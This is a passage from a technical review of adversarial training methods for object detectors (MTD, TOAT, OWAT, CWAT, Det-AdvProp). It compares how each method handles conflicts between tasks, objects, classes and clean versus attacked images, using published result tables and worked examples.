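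These additional tests compare MTD only with ordinary training. They show that adversarial training helps many detectors, but provide no evidence that choosing between two images is better than attacking the sum. The evidence for that claim comes from the PASCAL VOC table.

MTD is still in use. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) adds its own training method to MTD and selects which saved version of each detector to test using the sum of that version's clean score and its score under the MTD attack.

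### Is the summed attack really weaker?

Zhang and Wang explain the poor result of the summed attack by the conflict between the gradients. But MTD searches only a subset of the images that the summed attack may use, and it judges them by the same total loss. If both searches were exact, the summed attack would always find an image with at least as high a loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S_{\text{cls}} \cup S_{\text{reg}}} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

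The same holds for a single small step. Suppose an image has only two pixels, the classification loss has the gradient $(3, -1)$, and the box-regression loss has the gradient $(-1, 2)$. The two tasks disagree on both pixels, and their gradients sum to $(2, 1)$. Each attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign. If the slopes stay constant, the losses change as follows.

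| Attack | Direction | Classification loss | Box-regression loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (+, +) | +2ε | +1ε | +3ε |
| Classification only | (+, −) | +4ε | −3ε | +1ε |
| Box regression only | (−, +) | −4ε | +3ε | −1ε |

MTD would keep the classification image, which raises the total loss by only a third as much as the summed attack does. The two losses conflict in this example, since the summed attack raises each loss by less than an attack on that loss alone. But the summed attack still raises the total loss as much as possible, because for any gradients $g_{\text{cls}}$ and $g_{\text{reg}}$, a step in the directions $s$ changes the total loss by $\varepsilon \, s \cdot (g_{\text{cls}} + g_{\text{reg}})$, which is largest when $s$ matches the signs of the summed gradient.

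Conflict between the gradients therefore cannot by itself make the summed attack weaker in total loss. The detector trained on that attack also had the lowest clean AP50 of the four, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's explanation. If the two gradients had cancelled and left a weak attack, the detector would have trained on relatively easy images and should have kept more of its clean accuracy.

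### Other explanations for MTD's advantage

The summed attack could still do worse than MTD in practice because a single step of size 8 is a crude search and can overshoot. MTD takes two different steps and keeps the better one, which protects it against one bad step. To separate this effect from any benefit of the single-task attacks, Zhang and Wang could have given the summed attack two random starts and kept the image with the higher loss, or added the summed attack's image to MTD as a third candidate, but they did neither.

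Another possibility is that total loss is the wrong measure of a useful training image. In the two-pixel example, the classification attack raises the classification loss by 4ε and the summed attack raises it by 2ε. MTD therefore trains the detector on images that are close to the worst case for one task, even though the other task may become easier. This is direct preparation for the A_cls and A_reg tests, which each maximise one of the two losses. MTD's smaller advantage under DAG and RAP fits this explanation. The table has no test that maximises the sum of the two losses.

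Training on a variety of attacks may also help. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that training detectors on a mix of strong attacks, some aimed at object positions and others at object classes, made them more robust than training on any single attack. If this variety explains the gain, choosing at random between $x_{\text{cls}}$ and $x_{\text{reg}}$ should work about as well as MTD, without the computation needed to compare them.

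Later comparisons of MTD with the summed attack have produced conflicting results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, described below, MTD did better by four to five points, while Li, Chen and Hu found no clear advantage when they tested with smaller attack steps.

Other details of the training can matter more than the choice of loss. *LipSSD* describes an SSD trained with MTD against attacks that limit the overall length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. With batch normalisation, which rescales the features inside a network using averages over a batch, the detector scored 46.6 on clean images, 7.5 under A_cls and 24.9 under A_reg. A version without it scored 64.1, 16.8 and 33.3. The paper does not make fully clear whether the optimiser also changed between these two runs. Even so, the difference on clean images is nearly twice the gap between MTD and the summed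 attack in Zhang and Wang's table, where all the detectors used batch normalisation.

The main method in *LipSSD* limits how strongly a detector's internal features can respond to a change in the image. A version of this detector trained with MTD scored 3.6 points lower under A_cls and 1.4 points lower under A_reg than an ordinary SSD without batch normalisation that was also trained with MTD. It scored 15.3 points higher under an attack designed to swap class labels. The ordinary SSD's robustness was thus partly specific to the two attacks used in its training.

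### Clipping the two losses

Chen and colleagues object to MTD for a different reason. Because it attacks each loss on its own, its images may fail to disrupt both tasks. Their task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT) goes back to one attack on the sum but puts a ceiling on each loss:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min(L_{\text{cls}}, \beta_{\text{cls}}) + \min(L_{\text{reg}}, \beta_{\text{reg}}).$$

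Both losses are computed on the altered image $x + \delta$. The idea comes from work on universal perturbations, where a single pattern has to fool the model on many images and a ceiling on each image's loss keeps any one image from dominating.

The classification loss has no upper limit, so unless it is capped, an attack can keep raising the loss on a box without doing further damage. A loss of 6 on one box means the detector gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25%. Lowering this to 0.01% would add another 3.2 to the loss, although the detector almost certainly already fails to detect the object correctly. This is also one reason the image with the highest total loss may not reduce AP the most.

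Once a loss passes its ceiling, the clipped term is constant and its gradient is zero, so the attack follows only the other task's gradient. In the two-pixel example, suppose the classification loss has just passed $\beta_{\text{cls}}$. The next step follows the box-regression gradient $(-1, 2)$ alone, which raises the box-regression loss by 3 for each unit of step size and lowers the classification loss by 4. The classification loss may then drop below its ceiling, which restores its gradient. Two steps on the sum followed by one on the box-regression loss leave the classification loss unchanged and raise the box-regression loss by 5. Three steps on the sum would have raised the classification loss by 6 and the box-regression loss by 3. If both losses exceed their ceilings, the whole gradient is zero and the attack stops.

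The ceilings on the loss apply to the attack. The algorithm for Chen and colleagues' final method still updates the weights using the unclipped loss, so the detector keeps learning from its worst mistakes.

They compared several ceilings for SSD on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8 and ten-step test attacks. The AP50 scores include the following.

| $\beta_{\text{cls}}$ | $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ | Clean | A_cls | A_reg |
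|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 33.7 |

Chen and colleagues chose a ceiling of 6 for each loss. Compared with no ceilings, this gained 4.5 points under A_cls and 2.4 under A_reg but lost 3.9 on clean images. It also gave the best result under an attack on both losses that weights the classes equally. Ceilings of 2 for classification and 6 for box regression did better on clean images and under A_cls but much worse under that joint attack.

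The clean scores fall steadily as the ceilings rise from 2 to 8, which makes sense because low ceilings stop the attack early. But having no ceiling should be much like having a very high one, and without a ceiling the clean score jumps back to 46.9. Either the losses often went well above 8 during training, or results vary considerably from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues also ran this comparison on the same test images as their final results, so the chosen ceilings may partly fit those images.

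Even with clipping, TOAT scored lower than MTD. The paper's own implementation of MTD, which reuses gradients to train faster, scored 46.6 on clean images, 22.1 under A_cls and 35.1 under A_reg, slightly ahead of TOAT on all three. On COCO, MTD scored 24.2, 13.0 and 13.4, while TOAT scored 18.2, 9.8 and 12.3.

In these results, MTD leads the unclipped sum on PASCAL VOC by 4.8 points under A_cls and 4.1 under A_reg, although the different training procedures may account for some of this. Their clean scores are almost equal, so the large loss of clean accuracy that Zhang and Wang saw with the summed attack did not recur.

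### Attacking objectness in YOLO

For detectors with a separate objectness output, choosing between classification and box regression leaves out objectness, the most vulnerable part. In YOLOv4, the objectness loss penalises low objectness scores on boxes with an object and high scores on boxes without an object, while the classification loss covers only boxes with an object. SSD's classification loss also covers background boxes.

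Choi and Tian attacked each of the three losses separately. They used KITTI, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes, which they call COCO_traffic. On KITTI, the undefended YOLOv4 had an AP50 of 80.1. Ten-step PGD with a budget of 8 lowered this by only 9.6 points when attacking the classification loss and 10.7 when attacking the box regression loss. Attacking the objectness loss lowered it by 55.8 points, mostly by filling the image with false detections. On COCO_traffic, the drops were 3.6, 3.2 and 47.1 points, respectively.

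An attack on the sum of all three losses did almost as much damage as the objectness attack, with drops of 55.5 points on KITTI and 46.9 on COCO_traffic. Any conflict between the tasks therefore weakened the summed attack very little here, probably because objectness dominated the gradient.

Choi and Tian's training method extends MTD to three candidate images, one for each loss. It makes each candidate with one FGSM step at a budget of 4 and keeps the one with the highest total loss. It then updates the weights on the sum of the losses for that image and the clean one, although clean and attacked images can also pull the weights in different directions. Choi and Tian compared this method with MTD and with training against attacks on each loss alone or on the sum of the losses. They tested the trained detectors with ten-step PGD at a budget of 4, attacking either the objectness loss or the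 total loss.

| Loss attacked in training | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, total-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.4 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Classification only | 39.3 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Box regression only | 37.9 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Objectness only | 49.4 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Sum of all three | 39.7 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
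| MTD | 36.1 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Worst of the three | 42.3 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 33.6 |

On KITTI, attacking objectness alone worked best. It beat the worst-of-three rule by about 7 points, even though that rule selects the objectness image whenever that image has the highest loss. MTD did worse than training on either of its two attacks alone. On COCO_traffic, the worst-of-three rule was best, but it beat ordinary summed training by only 0.2 points in both tests. Summed training also beat MTD in all four columns, though this comparison isn't quite fair to MTD, which never attacks objectness.

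Choi and Tian suggest that classification and box regression conflict more on KITTI than on COCO_traffic. In their KITTI projection, the objectness cloud overlapped the other two, so they argue that training on objectness alone avoids the conflict. They did not test this by measuring the gradients on the two datasets. A simpler explanation is that objectness is YOLOv4's main weakness and both test attacks exploit it, so training against objectness attacks helps most. But that would not explain why the advantage of objectness training nearly disappears on COCO_traffic.

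Training against objectness can also defend against latency attacks, which fill an image with false boxes so that NMS takes much longer and the detector falls behind the camera. Wang (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, used the objectness loss as a stand-in for this attack during training and concentrated on the background. This restored the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small onboard computer. Some detectors have no objectness loss to attack. *Can't Slow Me Down* notes that in YOLOv8, objectness is part of the classification output, so an attack on classification already covers it.

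### Newer attempts to reduce the conflict

One way to reduce the conflict is to change the detector. In *Improving Deep Detector Robustness via Detection-Related Discriminant Maximization and Reorganization*, Choi, Lan and Tian (2025) concentrate the information needed for detection in fewer internal features and switch off the influence of the rest. They argue that this brings the gradients of the two tasks closer together, which makes the training attacks stronger. On KITTI, robustness rose by up to 12.4% without adversarial training and by up to 28.0% with it. The gain without adversarial training cannot come from stronger training attacks, so at least part of the benefit comes from removing the irrelevant features.

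Another option is to alter the gradients before adding them. When two gradients point in opposing directions, PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes from each the part that opposes the other. *DRIFT* (2026) applies it to patch attacks on robot-control models that produce an action by removing noise over several steps. Each step gives the attack a separate objective. PCGrad raised the attack's success rate from 92% to 100% with three objectives, from 77% to 100% with five, and from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten. The rate with ten objectives is still far below the 92% for three objectives without PCGrad.

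PCGrad may help FGSM and PGD attacks on detectors less, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient. For the gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, PCGrad gives $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$. Their sum, $(2.5, 2.5)$, has the same signs as the sum of the original gradients, so the attack takes the same step. With many pixels, some signs would change, but no single small step can raise the total loss more than the step from the ordinary sum. Any benefit would have to come from later steps or from a better balance between the tasks.

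One objective can also be neglected because its gradient is weaker, even when the gradients don't conflict. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports that when one image has to fool several models at once, the models' gradients mostly agree in direction but can differ greatly in strength. Those models all perform the same task, so this is only weak evidence about the angle between classification and box gradients. But Zhang and Wang also saw a difference in strength between those two gradients. PCGrad doesn't correct this difference when the gradients agree in direction, and clipping corrects it only after a loss has reached its ceiling.

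For backdoor repair, Dunnett and colleagues leave the box-regression loss out of the attack, which removes the conflict between tasks. They also restrict the attack to the predictions that match one chosen object. This excludes gradients from unrelated objects and background boxes, which removes the conflict between objects, but each attacked image then trains the detector to protect only one of its objects.

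## Balancing objects and classes within an image

Dunnett and colleagues avoid conflicts between objects by attacking one object at a time. Chen and colleagues instead keep every object in the attack and change each one's weight. Their object-wise adversarial training (OWAT) limits how much loss a single box can contribute. Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) also gives every class in the image the same total weight.

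### How some objects escape the attack

Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary SSD with ten-step PGD on its total loss, at a budget of 8. In their example images, the detector still finds some of the objects. This can happen because the total loss averages over all matched boxes, so it can be high even when the loss on some objects is low.

One cause is that the classification loss has no upper limit, so a single box can account for most of the total. The gradient that FGSM and PGD follow also depends more on boxes that the detector already gets wrong. If the detector gives the correct class a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the raw score of that class is $-(1-p)$. The size of this slope is almost 1 for a misclassified box with $p = 0.0025$, but 0.01 for a correctly classified box with $p = 0.99$. If both scores respond equally to a pixel, the misclassified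 box has about 100 times as much influence on the attack's direction at that pixel.

The other cause is that some classes have more boxes than others. If 18 boxes in a photograph belong to people and two to a dog, the people's boxes account for 90% of the terms in the average and usually determine the direction at any pixel that affects both classes.

### A ceiling for each box

OWAT deals with the first cause. It applies the ceilings from Chen and colleagues' task-oriented method, TOAT, to each box separately:

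$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \min(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{\,i}, \beta) + \min(\ell_{\text{reg}}^{\,i}, \beta) \right].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{cls}}^{\,i}$ and $\ell_{\text{reg}}^{\,i}$ are the two losses of matched box $i$ on the altered image, and $\beta$ is 6. In TOAT, once the classification loss for the whole image passes its ceiling, the attack stops raising any box's classification loss. In OWAT, it stops only for the boxes that have passed the ceiling. The formula includes only matched boxes, but according to the paper's appendix, the attack also uses a selection of background boxes.

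OWAT follows the research on universal perturbations more closely than TOAT does. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for a universal perturbation by maximising the average capped loss over a set of images:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i), \beta\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, a single pattern with a budget of 8 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to about 13%. OWAT replaces the images in this formula with the boxes of one image.

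The analogy to universal perturbations fits the pixels less well than the loss. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image, but two objects in a photograph mostly occupy different pixels, so the attack can use a different pattern for each object. The patterns conflict only at pixels that affect both objects.

Chen and colleagues' printed algorithm for their final method averages the attack gradient over a batch. Read literally, this would give every image in the batch the same perturbation. In the text, they describe a perturbation for each image, so the algorithm's notation is probably loose, but it could mislead someone who implements the method from the paper.

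Clipping each box worked better than clipping each task. On PASCAL VOC, OWAT scored 51.8 on clean images, 8.8 points more than TOAT with the same ceiling. It also scored 1.1 points more than TOAT under A_cls and 3.8 more under A_reg. Compared with the summed attack without a ceiling, OWAT scored 4.9 points more on clean images, 5.6 more under A_cls and 6.2 more under A_reg.

### Equal weight for each class

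CWAT keeps the ceilings and deals with the second cause. It groups the matched boxes by class, averages the loss within each class and then averages the results:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \left[ \min(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{\,i}, \beta) + \min(\ell_{\text{reg}}^{\,i}, \beta) \right].$$

$C$ is the number of classes present in the image, and $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes in class $c$. Each box of class $c$ therefore has weight $1/(C n_c)$ instead of $1/N$. The weights for the photograph with people and a dog are as follows.

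| | Person (18 boxes) | Dog (2 boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean, each box | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Ordinary mean, whole class | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Class-wise loss, each box | 1/36 | 1/4 |
| Class-wise loss, whole class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each dog box now counts nine times as much as a person box. Suppose raising a pixel by one unit adds 1 to the loss of each dog box and subtracts 0.3 from the loss of each person box. The ordinary mean changes by $(2 \times 1 - 18 \times 0.3)/20 = -0.17$, so the attack lowers the pixel, which makes the dog easier to detect. The class-wise loss changes by $2 \times \tfrac14 - 18 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac1{36} = +0.35$, so the attack raises the pixel, which makes the dog harder to detect.

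The new weights make no difference at a pixel that affects only the dog. They multiply the dog's gradient by five, but FGSM and PGD use only its sign. Class weights can change an attack step only at pixels where the gradients of different classes have opposite signs. This limits how much CWAT can differ from OWAT.

The weights depend on the number of matched boxes, not the number of objects. The 18 person boxes might belong to three people or to ten. In the SSD of Liu and colleagues, the smallest default boxes are about 30 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. A 30-pixel square object centred on one of them matches about seven default boxes. A 15-pixel object has an IoU above 0.5 with none of them, so it gets only the one match that SSD guarantees. If both objects are birds, the larger one still has about seven times the weight of the smaller one under CWAT.

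Small objects also lose the largest share of their accuracy under attack. Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO and attacked it with A_cls at a budget of 4. Its COCO AP fell by 45% on large objects, from 40.7 to 22.2, and by 63% on small ones, from 15.0 to 5.6. They suggest developing adversarial training specifically for small objects. Their experiment doesn't show whether the number of matched boxes contributes to the gap.

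CWAT corrects imbalance within an image, not across the dataset. If cows are rare in the training set, they remain rare. The weighting has no effect on a photograph that contains only cows, because there is only one class. Sometimes the weighting favours the class that is more common overall. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019) points out that the class balance in a batch can differ from that of the dataset. COCO has many more people than parking meters, but in a picture of one person beside a row of meters, CWAT gives the person's boxes more weight. Like the ceilings, the class weights apply only to the attack, so classes with more boxes still count for more when the algorithm updates the model.

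### Results on PASCAL VOC and COCO

Chen and colleagues also test detectors with PGD on $L_{\text{class}}$, which they call the class-wise attack (CWA). The AP50 scores below are for SSD at a budget of 8, with ten steps for each attack. MTD is their own fast version.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
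| PASCAL VOC | MTD | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | OWAT | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| PASCAL VOC | CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO | Ordinary | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO | MTD | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| COCO | OWAT | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| COCO | CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On PASCAL VOC, OWAT was slightly better than CWAT in every column, even under the attack that CWAT trains against, but the differences are half a point or less and may be due to chance. On COCO, CWAT beat MTD by 1.2 points under A_cls and 2.1 under A_reg, but was half a point worse on clean images. CWAT also beat OWAT by 4.2 points under A_cls and 2.6 on clean images. The comparison with OWAT is the better test of class weighting, because the two methods differ only in the weights.

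Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of classes per image. If an image has only one class, the CWAT and OWAT losses differ only by a constant factor, so the two attacks are the same. Lin and colleagues report that over 60% of PASCAL VOC images have only one class, compared with only 10% of COCO images. COCO images contain 3.5 classes on average and PASCAL VOC images fewer than two, so CWAT has much more opportunity to help on COCO.

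The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Chen and colleagues had compared the methods on test images grouped by number of classes. It also doesn't explain why OWAT fell three points behind MTD under A_cls on COCO after leading it on PASCAL VOC, since neither method weights classes. Li, Chen and Hu re-tested CWAT and found that it performed about as well as plain adversarial training, but they tested it only on PASCAL VOC, where class weighting should matter least.

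### How even is the robustness?

Chen and colleagues say that CWAT improves robustness evenly across classes, but their results for each class on PASCAL VOC do not support this. The table below shows some of these results next to the clean scores that Liu and colleagues report for an ordinary SSD.

| Class | Ordinary SSD, clean | OWAT under CWA | CWAT under CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.2 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
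| Person | 76.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Horse | 85.3 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Sheep | 73.9 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Bottle | 47.6 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Potted plant | 48.6 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Dog | 84.5 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Cat | 86.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Cow | 78.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 74.3 | 20.3 | 19.9 |

The CWAT detector scored 43.5 on cars and 3.3 on cows. Compared with OWAT, it did slightly better on the strongest class and worse on the weakest. Across all 20 classes, the standard deviation was 10.8 points for both detectors, so class weighting did not make robustness more even under this attack.

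There is some sign of a benefit from CWAT under two other attacks. With Chen and colleagues' version of the MTD attack, the standard deviation is 11.5 points for OWAT and 10.2 for CWAT. CWAT scores higher than OWAT on cows (8.9 versus 5.4) and dogs (11.6 versus 8.0), but lower on trains (25.1 versus 31.5). With an attack on the OWAT loss, the standard deviation is 11.7 for OWAT and 10.7 for CWAT. CWAT's mean score is about half a point lower than OWAT's under both attacks.

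Some of the gaps between classes exist before any attack. Bottles and potted plants are difficult for SSD even on clean images, which partly explains their low robust scores. Cats, dogs and cows are less difficult on clean images. The ordinary SSD scores higher on cats than on cars, and only 5.9 points lower on cows than on cars. Under CWA, the CWAT detector's gap between cars and cows is 40.2 points.

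Over all 20 classes, the correlation between the ordinary SSD's clean scores and the CWAT detector's scores under CWA is about 0.44, so clean accuracy accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in robustness between classes. This estimate is rough because the clean scores come from a different model. Adversarial training lowers SSD's clean AP50 by more than 20 points, and the drop may be larger for cows than for cars. A better estimate would require the CWAT detector's clean score on each class, but Chen and colleagues give only the average.

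They suggest that attacks fail on classes such as cars and bicycles because these tend to appear as large objects, which SSD handles differently. But cats and cows often fill much of a photograph too. Similarity between classes may matter more, since Liu and colleagues found that SSD often confuses similar classes, especially animals, even on clean images. A small change to the image may therefore be enough to make SSD label a cow as a horse or a sheep. However, this explanation is weakened by the fact that horses are fairly robust, and that confusion between classes was not among the main errors that Li, Chen and Hu counted on COCO.

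### Class gaps in later research

Later researchers adopted the class-wise attack but paid less attention to individual classes. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, use it to test their detector, RobustDet, and Li, Chen and Hu use it in their re-test. In their main results, both papers report only the average over classes. *Robust Onion* (2026) breaks robustness down by class for detectors that can look for any object named in a text prompt. It plots each class's robustness against the class's frequency and average object size, but it tests noise rather than adversarial attacks.

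Research on image classifiers suggests that unequal numbers are not the main cause of these gaps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that some classes are more vulnerable than others even after ordinary training, and that adversarial training tends to widen the gap. In CIFAR-10, cats are much more vulnerable than other classes, although every class has the same number of images and each image has only one label. Balancing the number of boxes cannot remove such a gap. Benz and colleagues warn that an attacker could concentrate on a weak class, which would be especially dangerous if that class were people in front of a self-driving car. People are among the more robust classes in Chen and colleagues' results, with a score of 31.6.

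The number of training examples also predicts accuracy poorly in ordinary detection. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* cites a study in which the class with the fewest examples had one of the best scores. For classifiers, *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to reduce the differences in robustness between classes by adjusting the labels during adversarial training. CWAT instead changes only the attack and trains the detector on the original labels.

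## Keeping clean and attacked images from interfering

MTD, OWAT and CWAT all change the attack used in training, and each lowers SSD's clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC by more than 20 points. Dong and colleagues blame this on a second conflict, between clean and attacked images. Weight changes that improve a detector on one kind of image tend to worsen it on the other.

Researchers have tried to reduce this conflict by giving each kind of image its own part of the network. Det-AdvProp uses separate normalisation statistics for each kind, which slightly raised clean accuracy, but its developers wanted robustness to natural image corruption and trained with very weak attacks. RobustDet uses different convolution filters for each kind. Dong and colleagues reported that it was strongly robust and had nearly normal clean accuracy, but the robustness disappeared when other researchers attacked it in smaller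 steps.

### Measuring the conflict

Dong and colleagues first measured how training on one kind of image changes the loss on the other. They used an SSD trained with MTD, which they had to re-implement because, as their code release notes, Zhang and Wang published no code. The supplement to their paper describes the procedure:

1. Pick two batches of images at random and compute the loss on the second.
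2. Train the detector for five steps on the first batch.
3. Compute the loss on the second batch again and subtract the earlier value.

They repeated this 3,000 times. When both batches were clean, the loss fell for most images, as it should. Training on clean images raised the loss on most attacked images, and training on attacked images raised it on most clean ones, with the second effect being larger.

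The attacked images were made using the detector as it was before the five steps. A new attack on the updated detector could find perturbations at least as harmful, so the measured rise in loss on attacked images is probably an underestimate.

However, some conflict like this is normal in any detector that has finished training on both clean and attacked images. When the sum of the two losses stops falling, their average gradients cancel, so unless both gradients are zero, any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The experiment therefore shows that this SSD trades performance on one kind of image for performance on the other, but not whether a different network or training method could do better on both.

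The second measurement, which Dong and colleagues call gradient entanglement, compares the gradients for the two kinds of image, layer by layer:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}}^\top \, g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ are the gradients of the training loss on clean and attacked images. If $g_{\text{adv}} = (2, 0)$ and $g_{\text{clean}} = (1, 3)$, then $R = 2/4 = 0.5$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the attacked images changes the clean loss by $-\eta R \lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert^2$, or $-2\eta$. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ is instead $(-1, 3)$, then $R = -0.5$ and the same step raises the clean loss by $2\eta$.

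In the adversarially trained SSD, $R$ was generally high but sometimes negative in the first few layers. Dong and colleagues count both as interference. They argue that a robust detector should already have learned the features that clean and attacked images share, leaving only unrelated features to learn, so the gradients should be nearly at right angles. But a positive $R$ means that a step on attacked images also lowers the clean loss. Only the negative values are direct evidence of a conflict, so the loss changes are stronger evidence than $R$.

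Dong and colleagues also think the conflict is worse for classification than for box regression. In the trained detectors, A_cls raised the classification loss much more than A_reg raised the box-regression loss, and the predicted boxes stayed fairly close to the objects. This comparison is rough because the two losses have different scales, but it agrees with Li, Chen and Hu's later finding that A_cls does more damage to trained detectors.

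### Separate statistics for attacked images

Batch normalisation is one place where the two kinds of image can interfere. A batch normalisation layer takes each feature channel, which is the output of one filter, and computes its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the batch. It then turns each value $z$ into

$$\gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + b,$$

where $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned. During training the layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance. It uses these stored statistics at inference, when there may be only one image.

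Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Normalization then maps an average clean value to −0.71 and an average attacked value to +0.71, before $\gamma$ and $b$ apply. The next layer must handle both, and clean images get the same shift at inference because the stored statistics come from the mixture. If each kind of image has its own statistics, both averages become 0.

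AdvProp, a training method for image classifiers, uses this idea. It adds an auxiliary set of statistics for attacked images and keeps the main set for clean ones. Both kinds of image still pass through the same convolution filters and help to train them. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, adapted the method to detectors and called the result Det-AdvProp. They had found that the benefits of stronger pre-training mostly faded once they trained the network for detection, so they moved the attacks into detection training itself. Each training step works as follows:

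1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. For each image, make one FGSM image from the classification loss and another from the box-regression loss, with the network using its auxiliary statistics.
3. Keep the one with the higher total loss, as in MTD.
4. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main statistics and on the attacked images with the auxiliary statistics.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of these two losses.

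After training, they discard the auxiliary set. Images aren't labeled as clean or attacked, so the detector would otherwise have to infer which set to use. The main set suits ordinary photographs, and using it alone keeps the detector the same size and speed as a normally trained one.

The finished detector combines the shared filters with the main statistics. An attacker would target this combination, but Det-AdvProp never trains it on attacked images. The shared filters may still provide some robustness, though the method gives no reason to expect as much as ordinary adversarial training provides.

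### What Det-AdvProp improves

Chen, Xie and colleagues tested the method on six sizes of EfficientDet, a family of single-stage detectors, from the small D0 to the much larger D5. They measured COCO AP on the normal validation images and on COCO-C, a version of those images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths each. The budget was 1 out of 255. These are the results for the medium-sized D3:

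| Training of EfficientDet-D3 | COCO | COCO-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8 | 28.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's adversarial training | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| Auxiliary statistics, attack on box regression | 47.1 | 30.0 |
| Auxiliary statistics, attack on classification | 47.2 | 30.5 |
| Auxiliary statistics, attack on total loss | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| Three sets of statistics | 46.7 | 30.6 |
| Det-AdvProp | 47.6 | 30.8 |

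Det-AdvProp gained 0.8 points on clean images, while Zhang and Wang's method, MTD, lost 1.5. This doesn't prove that the separate statistics caused the difference, because Det-AdvProp also trains on clean images, whereas MTD as originally published trains only on attacked ones. Training on both kinds with a single set of statistics would have separated the two effects, but the comparison didn't include that variant.

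More separation does not always improve results. The version with three sets has one for clean images, one for classification attacks and one for box-regression attacks. It did well on corrupted images, but on clean images it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Chen, Xie and colleagues suspect that the two attacked batches dominate training and leave the detector underfitted to clean images.

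Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. When Chen, Xie and colleagues trained the ordinary D3 for three times as long, its clean score rose from 46.8 to 47.0 and its COCO-C score didn't change. Det-AdvProp's gain on clean images is therefore 0.6 points when both methods use about the same amount of computation.

Larger detectors benefited more. For D0 to D2, the attack in the steps above lowered the clean score by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Only a milder attack, which pushes the detector towards random wrong labels, raised it slightly. With the milder attack, D0 scored 34.7 at a budget of 1 but 34.1 at a budget of 3, compared with 34.3 for ordinary training. D5 scored at least 0.2 points higher than with ordinary training at all three budgets. These results give little idea of what would happen at a budget of 8.

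The gain on COCO-C was largest for random noise, at over 4 points. This makes sense because noise, like the training attack, changes every pixel slightly. Chen, Xie and colleagues also ran the COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC 2012 without further training, and D3 improved from 65.7 to 66.2.

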